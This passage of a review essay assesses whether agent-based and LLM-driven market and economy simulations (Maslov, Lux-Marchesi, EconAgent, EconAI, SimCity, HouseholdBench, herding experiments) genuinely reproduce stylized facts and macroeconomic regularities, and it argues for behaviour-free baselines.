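2. With probability one half, the trader places a limit order, which waits in the order book until someone accepts its price. A buyer's price is the last transaction price minus a random amount, and a seller's is the last price plus a random amount.
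3. Otherwise the trader accepts the best waiting order on the other side. This trade removes that order and sets the new market price.

Nobody in this market has a forecast or a strategy, yet its price changes have fat tails and its volatility clusters. The tail index is about 2, at the heavy-tailed end of the range Cont gave for real data. The autocorrelation of absolute price changes decays as a power of the lag with an exponent of 0.5, a little above Cont's range of 0.2 to 0.4.

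The traders in Maslov's model have no memory, but their unfilled orders stay in the order book and affect later prices. Maslov notes that when the price stays in one place for a while, limit orders accumulate around it and hold it there. Where waiting orders are sparse, the next trade can happen at a price far from the last one. The density of orders changes slowly, which probably explains why calm and volatile periods both persist.

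Maslov's model fails to reproduce a more basic property, the rate at which price moves grow with time. The typical move over $T$ steps grows as $T^H$, where $H$ is the Hurst exponent. In a random walk $H$ is 1/2, so a move over 10,000 steps is typically 100 times as large as a move over one. In Maslov's market $H$ is 1/4, and the move is only 10 times as large. Price changes therefore tend to reverse, and traders could exploit that. Challet and Stinchcombe changed the model in 2001 so that several orders could arrive in one step and waiting orders could disappear. Their version kept the fat tails and the clustering, and *Limit Order Books* (2010) gives its Hurst exponent over long periods as about 1/2. Challet and Stinchcombe conjectured that the disappearing orders caused the change in the exponent.

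Random trading doesn't always produce fat tails. In a model by Daniels and colleagues, orders and cancellations arrive independently of each other and are spread evenly over prices. Mike and Farmer (2007), in *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility*, point out that the model's returns have thin tails and are autocorrelated, unlike real returns. *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* tested this kind of model on London Stock Exchange data. According to Dicks and Gebbie (2022), in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, the model explained 96% of the variance in the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) and 76% of the variance in how fast prices diffuse. Someone studying trading costs might therefore reasonably choose it over a model with realistic tails.

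### What random traders miss

Wheeler and Varner (2023), in *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations*, built a platform that can run more than 100,000 mostly random traders in 30 assets. They tested stylized facts only on a small version with one asset, where 70 traders buy or sell immediately in random amounts and another 70 place limit orders at random distances from the current price. One market maker quotes random spreads, and another learns to set its quotes for profit. Wheeler and Varner did not fit the model to historical prices.

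In ten simulated hours of trading, the market showed fat tails, volatility clustering, almost no autocorrelation in returns, and returns that looked more normally distributed over longer intervals. It also showed a gain/loss asymmetry, which Ratliff-Crain and colleagues did not find in intraday data on Dow stocks. Removing the market maker that learns made prices more volatile but did not eliminate any of the stylized facts.

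The model did not reproduce

- the leverage effect;
- the link between volume and volatility;
- the long memory of trading volume;
- the daily pattern of volume around the open and close;
- correlations between assets.

Wheeler and Varner attribute these failures to their traders acting on a fixed schedule and ignoring both volume and how an investment has performed. However, the traders who place limit orders do respond to past volatility. When it is higher, they spread their orders more widely, which leaves fewer orders near the current price. This rule may contribute to the clustering.

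The markets of Maslov and of Wheeler and Varner are counterexamples to the claim in *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* that zero-intelligence traders explain efficiency but not fat tails or volatility clustering. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, which proposes markets of trained trading bots, is still right that richer agents should have to outperform random ones on facts that random ones miss. The LLM markets in the previous section have not done so on the leverage effect or on the link between volume and volatility.

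### Traders who switch strategies

The fundamentalists and chartists in Lux and Marchesi's model have more psychology than random traders, but no language or foresight. The chartists are either optimists, who buy, or pessimists, who sell. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* describes the model's three parts.

Chartists change their mood by watching each other and the price. Pessimists turn optimistic at a rate proportional to $e^{U}$, and optimists turn pessimistic at a rate proportional to $e^{-U}$, with

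$$U=\alpha_1\,\frac{n_+-n_-}{n_c}+\frac{\alpha_2}{v_1}\,\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

$n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of optimists and pessimists, $n_c$ is their sum, $p$ is the price, and $v_1$ is how often chartists reconsider. The first term represents herding and the second represents trend-following. If $U$ is 0.5, a pessimist is 2.7 times as likely to change sides as an optimist.

Traders also move between the chartist and fundamentalist groups, by comparing the profits of the two strategies. A large gap between price and value makes the fundamentalist strategy attractive. Finally, the price tends to rise or fall in proportion to excess demand,

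$$ED=(n_+-n_-)\,t_c+n_f\,\gamma\,\frac{p_f-p}{p},$$

where $t_c$ is the size of a chartist's trade, $n_f$ is the number of fundamentalists, $p_f$ is the fundamental value, and $\gamma$ is how strongly fundamentalists react to a gap between value and price.

When the price equals the fundamental value and optimists balance pessimists, neither the chartist nor the fundamentalist strategy has an advantage, so the share of chartists drifts at random and sometimes crosses the threshold at which volatility jumps. The gap between price and value then widens, which draws traders back to the fundamentalist strategy and calms the market.

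*Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) attributes both the fat tails and the clustering to this alternation between calm and wild periods. Suppose returns are normally distributed every day, but volatility is three times as high on one day in ten. The excess kurtosis of the series is then 5.3, close to the DAX's 5.9. If the wild days also come in runs, volatility clusters. Any mechanism that switches a market between calm and wild periods will therefore produce both facts, which is why so many models reproduce them.

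Lux and Marchesi (1998), in *Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market*, report a tail index of about 2.6 and long memory in volatility. Their long-memory parameter of 0.85 corresponds to a decay exponent of about 0.3, which is within Cont's range.

Other tests have been less favourable. *Price Drops, Fluctuations, and Correlation in a Multi-Agent Model of Stock Markets* simulated the model with 500 agents and found that the autocorrelation of volatility decayed exponentially, whereas in real data it follows a power law. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* reports that as the number of agents grows, the fluctuations die out and returns become normally distributed.

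Researchers also disagree about which part of the model produces its results. *Volatility Cluster and Herding* found that herding alone fitted the DAX as well as the full model or better, and concluded that the feedback from prices matters less. The mechanism is hard to identify even in a model whose equations are all known, and it will be harder to identify when the decision rule is inside a language model.

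Many simpler models also reproduce stylized facts of real markets. In a model by Cont and Bouchaud, traders belong to groups that buy or sell as one. A few groups are very large, and when one of them trades, the price jumps. Versions of this model give a tail index near 3. The model in *Stylized facts from a threshold-based heterogeneous agent model* produces volatility clustering with agents who never change strategy, and the paper describes the causes of real clustering as still poorly understood. Beikirch and colleagues compared seven variants of a model by Franke and Westerhoff. In each variant, traders choose strategies by a different combination of past wealth, herding, predisposition and mispricing. Averaged over 200 runs, all seven had an excess kurtosis between 6.0 and 10.0 and a tail index between 2.5 and 3.3. These ranges resemble those of real market indices, and no variant was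 clearly the best.

### How much a match changes the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that LLM agents trade much as people do. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that they don't, and that the market's rules generate the stylized facts anyway. If a fact $F$ appears, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(B\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(F\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

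Suppose the fact appears with probability 0.95 under $A$ and 0.90 under $B$. Seeing it multiplies the odds of $A$ over $B$ by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. Someone who gave $A$ a 50% chance should raise that to 51%. The table compares this with a fact that random traders rarely reproduce, using invented probabilities of 0.60 under $A$ and 0.10 under $B$.

| Result | Probability under $A$ | Probability under $B$ | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
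|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fact appears | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Common fact is missing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Rarer fact appears | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 86% |
| Rarer fact is missing | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 31% |

Adding more common facts does not help much. Moving from even odds to ten to one would take 43 independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Cont's list has only eleven facts, and they overlap.

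Tuning the prompts until fat tails appear makes the evidence weaker still, because both probabilities then approach 1 and so does their ratio.

For the simpler models too, $P(F\mid B)$ should be an average over all the settings a modeller might reasonably have chosen, not just the ones that worked. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* reports that variants of the Cont-Bouchaud model give realistic results only under very specific settings. If a simpler model needs that much tuning and a market of LLM agents does not, a match favours the LLM agents by a factor of more than 1.06. To find out whether the LLM market needs less tuning, its builders would have to report how often the facts appear across different prompts, models and market rules.

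### Replacing the LLM

A researcher can measure $P(F\mid B)$ with a behaviour-free baseline, which is the same simulation with the LLM's decisions replaced by random or fixed ones. A published zero-intelligence model is a poor substitute because its price rule and surrounding traders differ from the simulation's. For TwinMarket, a baseline would keep the call auction, the 10% price limit and the investors' starting wealth, but draw each order at random. It should also keep the agents' usual order sizes and trading frequency, because otherwise any difference between the baseline and the LLM simulation could come from the amount of trading alone.

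*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) uses a behaviour-free policy as a baseline for screening validation targets. It rejects any regularity that the baseline reproduces. This screen ruled out one of the two headline regularities of EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households are LLM agents.

Itkin's main proposal is to replace each LLM agent with a small fitted model. The researcher first asks the LLM for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, using the simulation's prompts in a range of situations. The researcher then fits a rule with 2 to 12 parameters to those decisions and uses a laptop to simulate a society of agents that follow it. The fit uses only individual decisions, so the aggregate pattern remains an independent test. The LLM queries for the whole study cost a few dollars.

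Whether the replacement works depends mainly on what the agents see. If they all react to one shared signal, such as the inflation rate, individual errors average out. With 100 times as many agents, the error is a tenth as large. If they react to their own community or neighbours, some error remains no matter how many agents there are.

Itkin applied the method to TwinMarket and could not reproduce its stylized facts from the agents' decisions alone. The LLMs were DeepSeek and GPT-4o, and the situations consisted of the recent price trend, what other investors were doing, and the agent's own profit or loss. With both LLMs, the fitted trader followed trends, herded and sold winners. These are human habits, and selling winners is one of the habits Yang and colleagues gave their agents.

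Itkin then put the fitted trader into a minimal market where the price responds to the balance of orders. The excess kurtosis of returns was about 0 at a moderate price impact, and it rose above 7 when Itkin raised the price impact and left the trader unchanged. The same behaviour can therefore produce either normally distributed returns or tails as fat as a stock index's, depending on the price impact, which the LLM's decisions do not determine.

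Feedback explains the difference. A price rise leads trend-followers to buy, and their buying raises the price again. When price impact is moderate, each round of buying is smaller than the last and the disturbance fades, but when it is high, the rounds can grow and turn a small shock into a large move.

The traders' behaviour still matters in this explanation. If price impact is proportional to the order imbalance, and traders ignore prices and each other, a higher impact multiplies every return by the same factor and leaves the kurtosis unchanged. The fat tails would then need both a strong price impact and traders who react to prices or each other. Running random traders at the same high impact would test this.

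The experiment does not show where TwinMarket's fat tails come from. Itkin's market had no call auction, and its fitted trader had no news or written beliefs. TwinMarket's agents also mainly read what investors who trade like them write, and Itkin's theory predicts that a single average agent will be inaccurate under that design. There is also no published kurtosis for TwinMarket to compare with.

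Beikirch and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a rule-based market. They kept the agents and changed only how the price responded to excess demand (demand minus supply). Excess kurtosis averaged 27.0 when the price responded to changes in excess demand and about 0 when it responded to the level.

Dicks and Gebbie changed the traders instead. They added an agent that used reinforcement learning to trade a large order cheaply, and most of the statistics they used to measure stylized facts barely changed. The exception was the Hurst exponent, which fell because the agent split its order into pieces. Adding one learning agent is a smaller change than using a new price rule, but both experiments suggest that the usual stylized facts depend more on how a market sets prices than on how its traders make decisions.

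### What a match can still establish

Despite equifinality, a match shows that a simulation's agents and rules together are sufficient to produce a stylized fact such as fat tails, although other combinations may be too. Lux and Marchesi's model, for example, showed that a market can create fat tails in returns even when the news has none. Before such models, an economist could argue that returns have fat tails because news does. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) draws a similar lesson from zero-intelligence models. Some of them predict the distribution of volatility well even though their prices are not efficient, which suggests that the distribution may not depend on efficiency.

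A match from a market of LLM agents shows only that agents without hand-written trading rules can sustain a market with realistic returns, given a particular set of prompts, investor profiles and price rules. It does not show that the LLM's reasoning was necessary.

Failures are often more informative than matches. In the table, missing a common fact halves the odds, while matching it hardly changes them. Tests against stylized facts have exposed faults in simple models, such as the thin tails in Daniels and colleagues' market and the wrong Hurst exponent in Maslov's. But a failure alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the agents, the market or their combination. If Beikirch and colleagues had tried only the price rule that gave normal returns, they might have blamed the agents.

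Some tests also distinguish between models much better than others, especially tests that compare magnitudes. Mike and Farmer measured how traders on the London Stock Exchange choose prices, cancel orders and alternate between buying and selling, then simulated the resulting order flow without fitting anything to prices. For ten samples of stocks with low volatility, the predictions were very good. In one sample of Shell shares, the average price move between orders was 0.074% in the simulation and 0.077% in reality. The model failed for more volatile stocks. For BPB, the simulated average was 0.085% and the real one was 0.228%. The simulated tails were fat in both groups, so the model would have passed for every stock if the test had checked only for fat tails.

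The time pattern of volatility can also help distinguish between models. *Volatility Cluster and Herding* used the way volatility clustering fades in the DAX to rule out models with only two components, which would have passed a simple check for clustering.

The leverage effect and the volume facts are good candidates for a test because Wheeler and Varner's random traders miss them. A match on these facts would exclude purely random trading but not every simple rule, so it wouldn't prove human-like reasoning. In the Cont-Bouchaud model, for example, adding one rule, that traders become more active when prices rise, is enough to link volume with the size of price changes. TwinMarket would be a fair place to test the leverage effect because its agents trade indexes at daily intervals, where the effect is relatively strong. The test would need a much longer run, and a second run with random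 orders in the same auction.

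## Do economies of LLM agents reproduce macroeconomic regularities?

Researchers who simulate whole economies with LLM agents usually test them on the Phillips curve (wages or prices rise faster when unemployment is low) and Okun's law (unemployment tends to fall when inflation-adjusted output grows quickly). The paper on EconAgent, the simulated economy mentioned in the previous section, reports both. Okun's law follows from how the program computes output, regardless of what the households do. The Phillips curve does depend on the households, but its strength varies with the prompt, the LLM and the number of households.

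### A month in EconAgent

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 households for 20 years, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 making their decisions. Each household has a name, an age, a job and a wage, and the ages and wages follow US data for 2018. The simulation has no firms. Every month, the prompt lists the household's expected wage, savings, recent spending and taxes, along with the price of goods and the interest rate. The LLM returns two numbers between 0 and 1, the household's willingness to work and the share of its money that it wants to spend.

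A program with fixed rules does everything else:

1. **Work.** A household with a willingness of 0.9 works with probability 0.9. A worker puts in 168 hours, earns an hourly wage and produces one unit of goods per hour.
2. **Taxes.** The government taxes income at the 2018 federal rates and returns the revenue to all households in equal shares. What remains of a household's income goes into its savings.
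3. **Wages and prices.** The program compares the goods in stock, $G$, with the amount that households want to buy, $D$:

$$\bar\varphi=\frac{D-G}{\max(D,G)}.$$

Wages and the price rise in a shortage and fall in a glut. The size of each change is random, up to $0.05|\bar\varphi|$ for a wage and $0.10|\bar\varphi|$ for the price. For example, if there are 1,000 units in stock and demand for 800, wages fall by up to 1% and the price by up to 2%.

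4. **Shopping.** Households buy in random order, as far as the stock allows.

Once a year, savings earn interest and a bank resets the rate using a Taylor rule, a formula that raises the rate when inflation is above target and lowers it when unemployment is high.

The unemployed households in this economy are those whose random draw came out as "no work". Employers never turn anyone away, so every household can work every month. The prompt, however, describes unemployment as involuntary: "In the previous month, you became unemployed and had no income." Li and colleagues chose this wording to make the LLM recognize the risk of unemployment and become more willing to work.

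### What EconAgent reports

After the third year, inflation stayed between −5% and 5%, and unemployment was generally between 2% and 12%. Annual unemployment correlated negatively with wage inflation (−0.619), as the Phillips curve predicts, and unemployment growth correlated negatively with real output growth (−0.918), as Okun's law predicts. When households followed rules from older agent-based models, inflation sometimes exceeded 20% and the Phillips curve sloped upward.

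Twenty years provide only about twenty annual observations. Even if the years were independent, a 95% confidence interval around −0.619 would run from about −0.24 to −0.83. The magnitude is therefore uncertain, although the sign is fairly secure.

In older models with rule-based households, firms hire the workers. EconAgent has no firms, so Li and colleagues had to write a new rule for when the rule-based households in their comparison would work. The failure of this hybrid doesn't show that rule-based households must fail in general.

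Li and colleagues also checked whether individual households respond to economic conditions. For each of the 100 households, they regressed the 240 monthly decisions on variables such as wage, savings and the price of goods. Savings had a statistically significant effect on spending in all 100 households, and the expected wage had a statistically significant effect on willingness to work in 60. They call this consistent with common sense, but their table counts significant effects without giving their direction, so a household that worked less whenever its expected wage rose would also be counted as a success.

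### Okun's law without behaviour

Itkin rebuilt EconAgent's market and applied the behaviour-free baseline to both regularities. When households worked at random with probability one half, the Okun correlation was −0.998, stronger than the −0.918 obtained with GPT-3.5.

EconAgent's equations explain why. Each worker produces 168 units a month, so annual real output is a constant times the number of months that households worked. If $u_n$ is the unemployment rate in year $n$ and $Y_n$ is real output, then

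$$Y_n = k\,(1-u_n), \qquad \frac{Y_n-Y_{n-1}}{Y_{n-1}}=-\frac{u_n-u_{n-1}}{1-u_{n-1}},$$

where $k$ depends only on the number of households, their productivity and the price in the first year. If unemployment rises from 5% to 7%, output must fall by 2.1%, whatever the households were thinking. In Itkin's version, a straight line through output and the number of workers has an $R^2$ of 0.996. In a real economy, output also depends on productivity, hours and equipment, so Okun's law could fail there. In EconAgent it can't, and its appearance shows nothing about the LLM.

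The correlation is probably weaker with GPT-3.5 because Li and colleagues measured unemployment by its percentage growth. A rise from 2% to 4% is growth of 100%, and a rise from 10% to 12% is growth of only 20%, yet output falls by about 2% in both cases, so the points scatter around the line. When households decide by coin toss, unemployment stays close to 50%, a given rise in percentage points always produces nearly the same percentage growth, and the correlation is close to −1.

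### The Phillips curve depends on when households work

Wages in EconAgent respond only to the imbalance between the demand for goods and the stock of goods. No equation links wages directly to unemployment, so a negative correlation between unemployment and wage inflation has to come from the households' decisions.

Itkin found that one household decision, to work more when prices are rising, is enough to produce a Phillips curve. A shortage pushes up wages and prices together, so these households work more, and unemployment is low, in the same years that wages rise. Itkin fitted a 12-parameter rule to the decisions of artificial households that behave this way, and the simulated economy had a correlation of −0.569 between unemployment and wage growth, with a standard deviation of 0.138. The correlation vanished when Itkin fitted the same rule to households without this habit.

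Li and colleagues instead attribute the Phillips curve to cautious spending, because households planned to spend a much smaller share of their money in the year with the highest unemployment than in the year with the lowest. This is plausible, since lower spending reduces demand and therefore wages. But when Itkin varied one kind of behaviour at a time, changes in consumption could not produce a correlation stronger than about −0.43. Labour that responds to prices could produce one of −0.80, while labour that responds to employment produced a positive correlation, which is the wrong sign for a Phillips curve.

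Random households produce Okun's law but not the Phillips curve, so the Phillips curve is a better test of LLM agents. But a simple rule that makes households work more when prices rise produces an even stronger curve than GPT-3.5 did.

### How much the prompt and the model matter

Itkin then used decisions from a real LLM, DeepSeek, and varied whether the prompt had the model reason step by step before answering and whether it stated the inflation figure plainly or in dramatic language. For each of the four combinations, Itkin fitted the small rule to DeepSeek's decisions and ran an economy of 100 households that followed the fitted rule, with 24 random seeds. The table gives the average Phillips correlation and its standard deviation across runs.

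| | Plain wording | Dramatic wording |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | −0.43 ± 0.18 | +0.04 ± 0.21 |
| Reasoning | −0.73 ± 0.10 | −0.66 ± 0.12 |

With reasoning, the Phillips curve was strong under both wordings, but without reasoning, a change of wording was enough to eliminate it. Averaged over the two wordings, reasoning changed the correlation by 0.50.

The effect is large, although the evidence comes from one model and two prompt wordings. It is a problem for simulating people because nobody knows whether a prompt with step-by-step reasoning represents a household better than one without it, and that choice determines whether the simulated economy has a Phillips curve.

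The Phillips correlation was also stronger with more households. In the economy fitted to artificial households, it strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500. With DeepSeek's decisions and a short prompt without reasoning, it went from −0.34 to −0.61. Each household's random choices add noise to the unemployment rate, and in a larger population more of this noise averages out. Li and colleagues concluded after a run with 300 households that their results were insensitive to the number of households, but their evidence is for the inflation rate, not the Phillips correlation.

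Changing the LLM has a similar effect. With the same reasoning prompt, the main DeepSeek model gave −0.665, while sibling models gave −0.78 and −0.84. Itkin calls the exact value "a model-and-prompt fingerprint". The published −0.619 is close to the result for 100 households when DeepSeek reasons, and also to the result for 500 when it doesn't. We therefore can't infer from it how households decide, and it would be a mistake to use it as a target for later simulations.

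Itkin obtained these results from a reconstruction of EconAgent that replaces the LLM with fitted rules, and did not rerun the original GPT-3.5 households. But reruns with actual LLMs are consistent with the results. *Shachi* ran EconAgent with several LLMs for 240 months each, and the economies behaved differently depending on the model.

### Later simulated economies

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, extended EconAgent with firms, long-term memory and an index of each household's economic sentiment. They report a Phillips correlation of −0.522 and the expected relation between unemployment and output. In their comparison, EconAgent failed at least one of these two tests, although Li and colleagues had reported that it passed both. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, so the change of model may explain the difference.

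They attribute EconAI's Phillips curve to cautious households that cut spending when they fear unemployment, and they stress that nobody hard-coded the slope. However, part of the behaviour is in the code. When a household's confidence is low, the program adjusts the LLM's answers with

$$p_w \leftarrow \sigma(p_w-\theta\,\mathrm{ESI}),\qquad p_c \leftarrow \sigma(p_c+\beta\,\mathrm{ESI}),$$

where $p_w$ is willingness to work, $p_c$ is the share spent, ESI is the sentiment index, $\theta$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A pessimistic household spends less and works more. The lower spending pushes wages down while the extra work pushes unemployment down too, so this rule should weaken the Phillips curve. The formula also has a strange side effect if the program applies it as printed. With neutral sentiment, a willingness to work of 0 becomes 0.50 and a willingness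 of 1 becomes 0.73, so most of the difference between the LLM's answers disappears. It is hard to tell where the −0.522 comes from without a run in which random numbers replace the LLM's answers.

In EconAI, output depends on capital as well as labour, so Okun's law is not an exact identity. But output still rises with hours worked by construction, so households that act at random might well reproduce the law there too.

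*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a larger economy. An LLM, again mostly GPT-4o-mini, makes the decisions for up to 1,000 households, the firms, a government and a central bank. Households move in during the first three years, and the simulation then runs for another twelve. Firms set their own prices and wages, advertise jobs and lay off workers, so unemployment no longer depends only on households' choices.

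With firms and more than ten kinds of goods, Feng and colleagues could test a longer list of regularities. Besides the Phillips curve and Okun's law, they report

- the Beveridge curve: job vacancies are high when unemployment is low;
- Engel's law: richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food;
- demand that falls as prices rise, and falls less for necessities such as food;
- investment that fluctuates more than consumption.

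All of these appeared, and the results held in three runs with different random seeds. In the paper's comparison, two older rule-based models reproduced Okun's law but not the Phillips curve, and one of them also reproduced the Beveridge curve.

SimCity's rules may again produce some of these regularities. Every household must spend a minimum amount on essential goods. If the minimum for food is $300, it takes up 30% of a monthly income of $1,000 and 10% of an income of $3,000. Engel's law would then appear even if all households divided the rest of their money in the same arbitrary proportions. Investment is also uneven by design, because households pay into a common pool, which funds a new firm only when it holds enough money and a model approves. Feng and colleagues compare SimCity with other simulators but not with a version in which households choose at random, so the LLM's contribution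 is unknown.

Feng and colleagues note that recent estimates for real economies find that the Phillips curve has a small slope and has flattened in recent decades, so a simulation with a steeper curve is not necessarily more realistic. This applies to EconAgent as well. A strong correlation does not imply a steep slope either, because a correlation of −0.619 measures only how closely the points follow a line. Economists mostly argue about the slope, which is how far inflation moves when unemployment changes by one percentage point. Feng and colleagues also state that they have not calibrated SimCity quantitatively to real data and that its output is not a prediction.

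### Comparing LLM households with real ones

A simulated economy can reproduce aggregate patterns even when its households behave unrealistically. Surveys offer a more direct test of household behavior because they record what individual households did or expected. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) uses six US surveys to build 32 prediction tasks. Thirteen of the tasks come from the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which asks people about topics such as future inflation, their chance of losing their job and how they would use extra income.

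In each task, an LLM reads a household's background, its recent history and the state of the economy, and predicts the household's answer. Some tasks add a policy or a shock, such as a tax rebate or a job loss. For numerical answers, Huang and colleagues divide the model's total error by the error of a forecast that nothing will change:

$$\text{RelMAE}=\frac{\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|}{\sum_i|\tilde y_i-y_i|}.$$

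Here $y_i$ is the household's real answer, $\hat y_i$ the LLM's prediction and $\tilde y_i$ the no-change forecast. A value below 1 means the LLM adds information.

The best of the 13 LLMs, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 0.878. XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method trained separately on each task, scored 0.811. Most of the open-weight models were about as accurate as the no-change forecast, and the smallest was much worse. On the tasks with a policy or shock, Fable 5.1 reduced the error by 13.6% without being trained for them. Performance did not drop for survey data released after the models' training, so memorized answers probably don't explain the results. The best current LLMs therefore contain some accurate information about households. But EconAgent, EconAI and SimCity ran on much older models that Huang and colleagues did not test.

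Even the best models make errors that matter for a simulated economy. In one task, models predict what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while Fable 5.1 and two leading OpenAI models predicted 30% to 40%. In the simplest textbook model, one household's spending is another's income, so if households spend a share $s$ of any extra income, an extra dollar raises total income by $1/(1-s)$ dollars, which is 1.05 dollars when $s=0.05$ and 1.54 dollars when $s=0.35$. Aggregate spending depends on the average household, not the median one, so the real error could be smaller or larger. Still, it would be risky to predict the effects of a tax cut using a simulation with such households, even if it reproduced a Phillips curve.

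LLM households also vary too little. About half of the unemployed workers in the data were still unemployed a month later, but the three leading models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. The models also failed to predict any of the cases in which a worker stopped looking for a job. Reducing the share of unemployed workers who leave unemployment each month from half to 6% would lengthen the average spell from two months to about 17.

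Part of this error may arise because these tasks ask for a single outcome. A forecaster who thinks each worker has a 55% chance of staying unemployed, and must pick one outcome per worker, will pick unemployment every time. EconAgent avoids this problem by asking agents how willing they are to work and then drawing the outcome at random. SimCity could be affected, because its households return a definite action.

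LLMs are also weak at simulating expectations. On the five tasks that ask for probabilities, such as the chances of different inflation rates, no LLM did better than the no-change forecast. In the four of these tasks that involve no policy or scenario, 27% of people repeated their previous answer exactly, while the LLMs changed theirs too readily.

Simulated expectations can also be unrealistic because an economy has too few prices. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses LLMs as simulated survey respondents, cites evidence that grocery prices raise people's inflation expectations, and focuses on goods that households see often, such as food and energy. EconAgent has one good with one price, so its households can't overreact to grocery prices as real ones do.

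Huang and colleagues tried to improve the predictions by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on about 100,000 survey answers and averaging 16 predictions for each household. On ordinary numerical tasks, its RelMAE fell from 1.14 to 0.87, slightly better than Fable 5.1's 0.89. They left tasks with policies and shocks out of the training to test whether the improvement would carry over. RelMAE on those tasks fell from 1.43 to 1.13, which was still worse than forecasting that households would not respond at all. Fable 5.1 scored 0.86 without this training. A small model trained on past surveys is therefore not yet an adequate substitute for a leading model in simulations meant to test new policies.

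## Do LLM traders herd and form bubbles as people do?

Economists have recorded how people trade in laboratory markets with exact rules, so researchers can give LLMs the same instructions and compare their decisions with people's. In most of these experiments, LLMs herd less than people and keep prices closer to an asset's value. But some models produce bubbles as large as human ones, and when LLMs recommend songs, most follow the crowd more than people do.

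### How a cascade starts, and how a price can stop it

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that sensible people can copy each other even when their own information points the other way. Suppose people decide in turn whether to buy an asset at a fixed price. The asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has a private signal that is right two times in three. A good signal doubles the odds that the asset is good, and a bad signal halves them. Everyone sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them.

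Ann has a good signal and buys, and so does Bob. Carol's signal is bad. If both purchases reveal good signals, her odds that the asset is good are

$$2\times 2\times \tfrac12 = 2,$$

a probability of two thirds, so she buys anyway. She would also have bought with a good signal, so her purchase tells the next person nothing. Dan therefore faces the same odds as Carol and buys too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade: the best choice no longer depends on a person's own signal.

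The example assumes that Bob would not have bought with a bad signal, but a bad signal would have brought his odds to 1 and left him indifferent. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), an indifferent person tosses a coin. Bob's purchase then multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and Carol's odds are also 1.25. She still buys, but her odds now correspond to a probability of 56% instead of 67%.

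Cascades can easily be wrong. If people follow their own signals when they are indifferent, a cascade starts as soon as buyers outnumber refusers by two, or the reverse, and one cascade in five leads to the wrong choice. A group that pooled a hundred signals would almost never be wrong, but once a cascade starts, people's choices no longer reveal their signals.

A price that adjusts to trades can prevent this. Suppose the asset is worth 100 if good and 0 if bad, and a dealer resets the price after each trade to the asset's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50, then rises to 67 after Ann buys and to 80 after Bob buys. Carol has a bad signal and values the asset at 67, so she sells at 80. With a good signal, she would value it at 89 and buy. Because her trade depends on her signal, it reveals new information and no cascade starts.

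This works only if the dealer learns as much from each trade as the traders do. If the dealer suspects that many trades are random, the price moves too little and copying can become profitable again.

### LLMs in an experiment designed for finance professionals

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, repeats a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. The asset is worth 0 or 100, and signals about its value are right 70% of the time. Before each trade, every participant states whether they would buy, sell or do neither if their signal were good, and if it were bad. A computer then picks one participant to trade, and the price adjusts. Because participants answer for both signals, the experimenters can see directly who ignores the signal.

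Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 LLM agents, who saw the price, past trades and their own earlier reasoning. They ran the experiment with four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

The experiment has two main versions. In the first, the price adjusts fully, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the second, the dealer assigns only a 15% probability to there being any news and moves the price cautiously. After two purchases, the price is about 58, but an informed trader with a bad signal should value the asset at about 69, so buying against the signal is profitable. The table uses figures from a 2026 version of the study by Hansen and Lee.

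| Share of decisions | People, full adjustment | LLMs, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | LLMs, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, make no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Trade with the majority whatever the signal (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trade against the majority whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
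| Same trade whatever the signal, no majority | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The LLMs never herded and the professionals rarely did, a difference of only five or six percentage points. The human figures are partly estimates because Cipriani and Guarino did not report how often buyers or sellers were in the majority, so Hansen and Lee simulated it. The LLMs and professionals differed much more in how often they followed both signals, particularly when prices adjusted slowly.

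The LLMs' explanations suggest that they avoided herding because they ignored the other traders. In one session, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, which would have been correct if there had been no trades. After those trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so a trader should have bought with either signal.

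The same mistake explains the trades against the majority. Once the price rises above 70, an agent that ignores past trades sells even if it has a good signal, because the asset seems too expensive.

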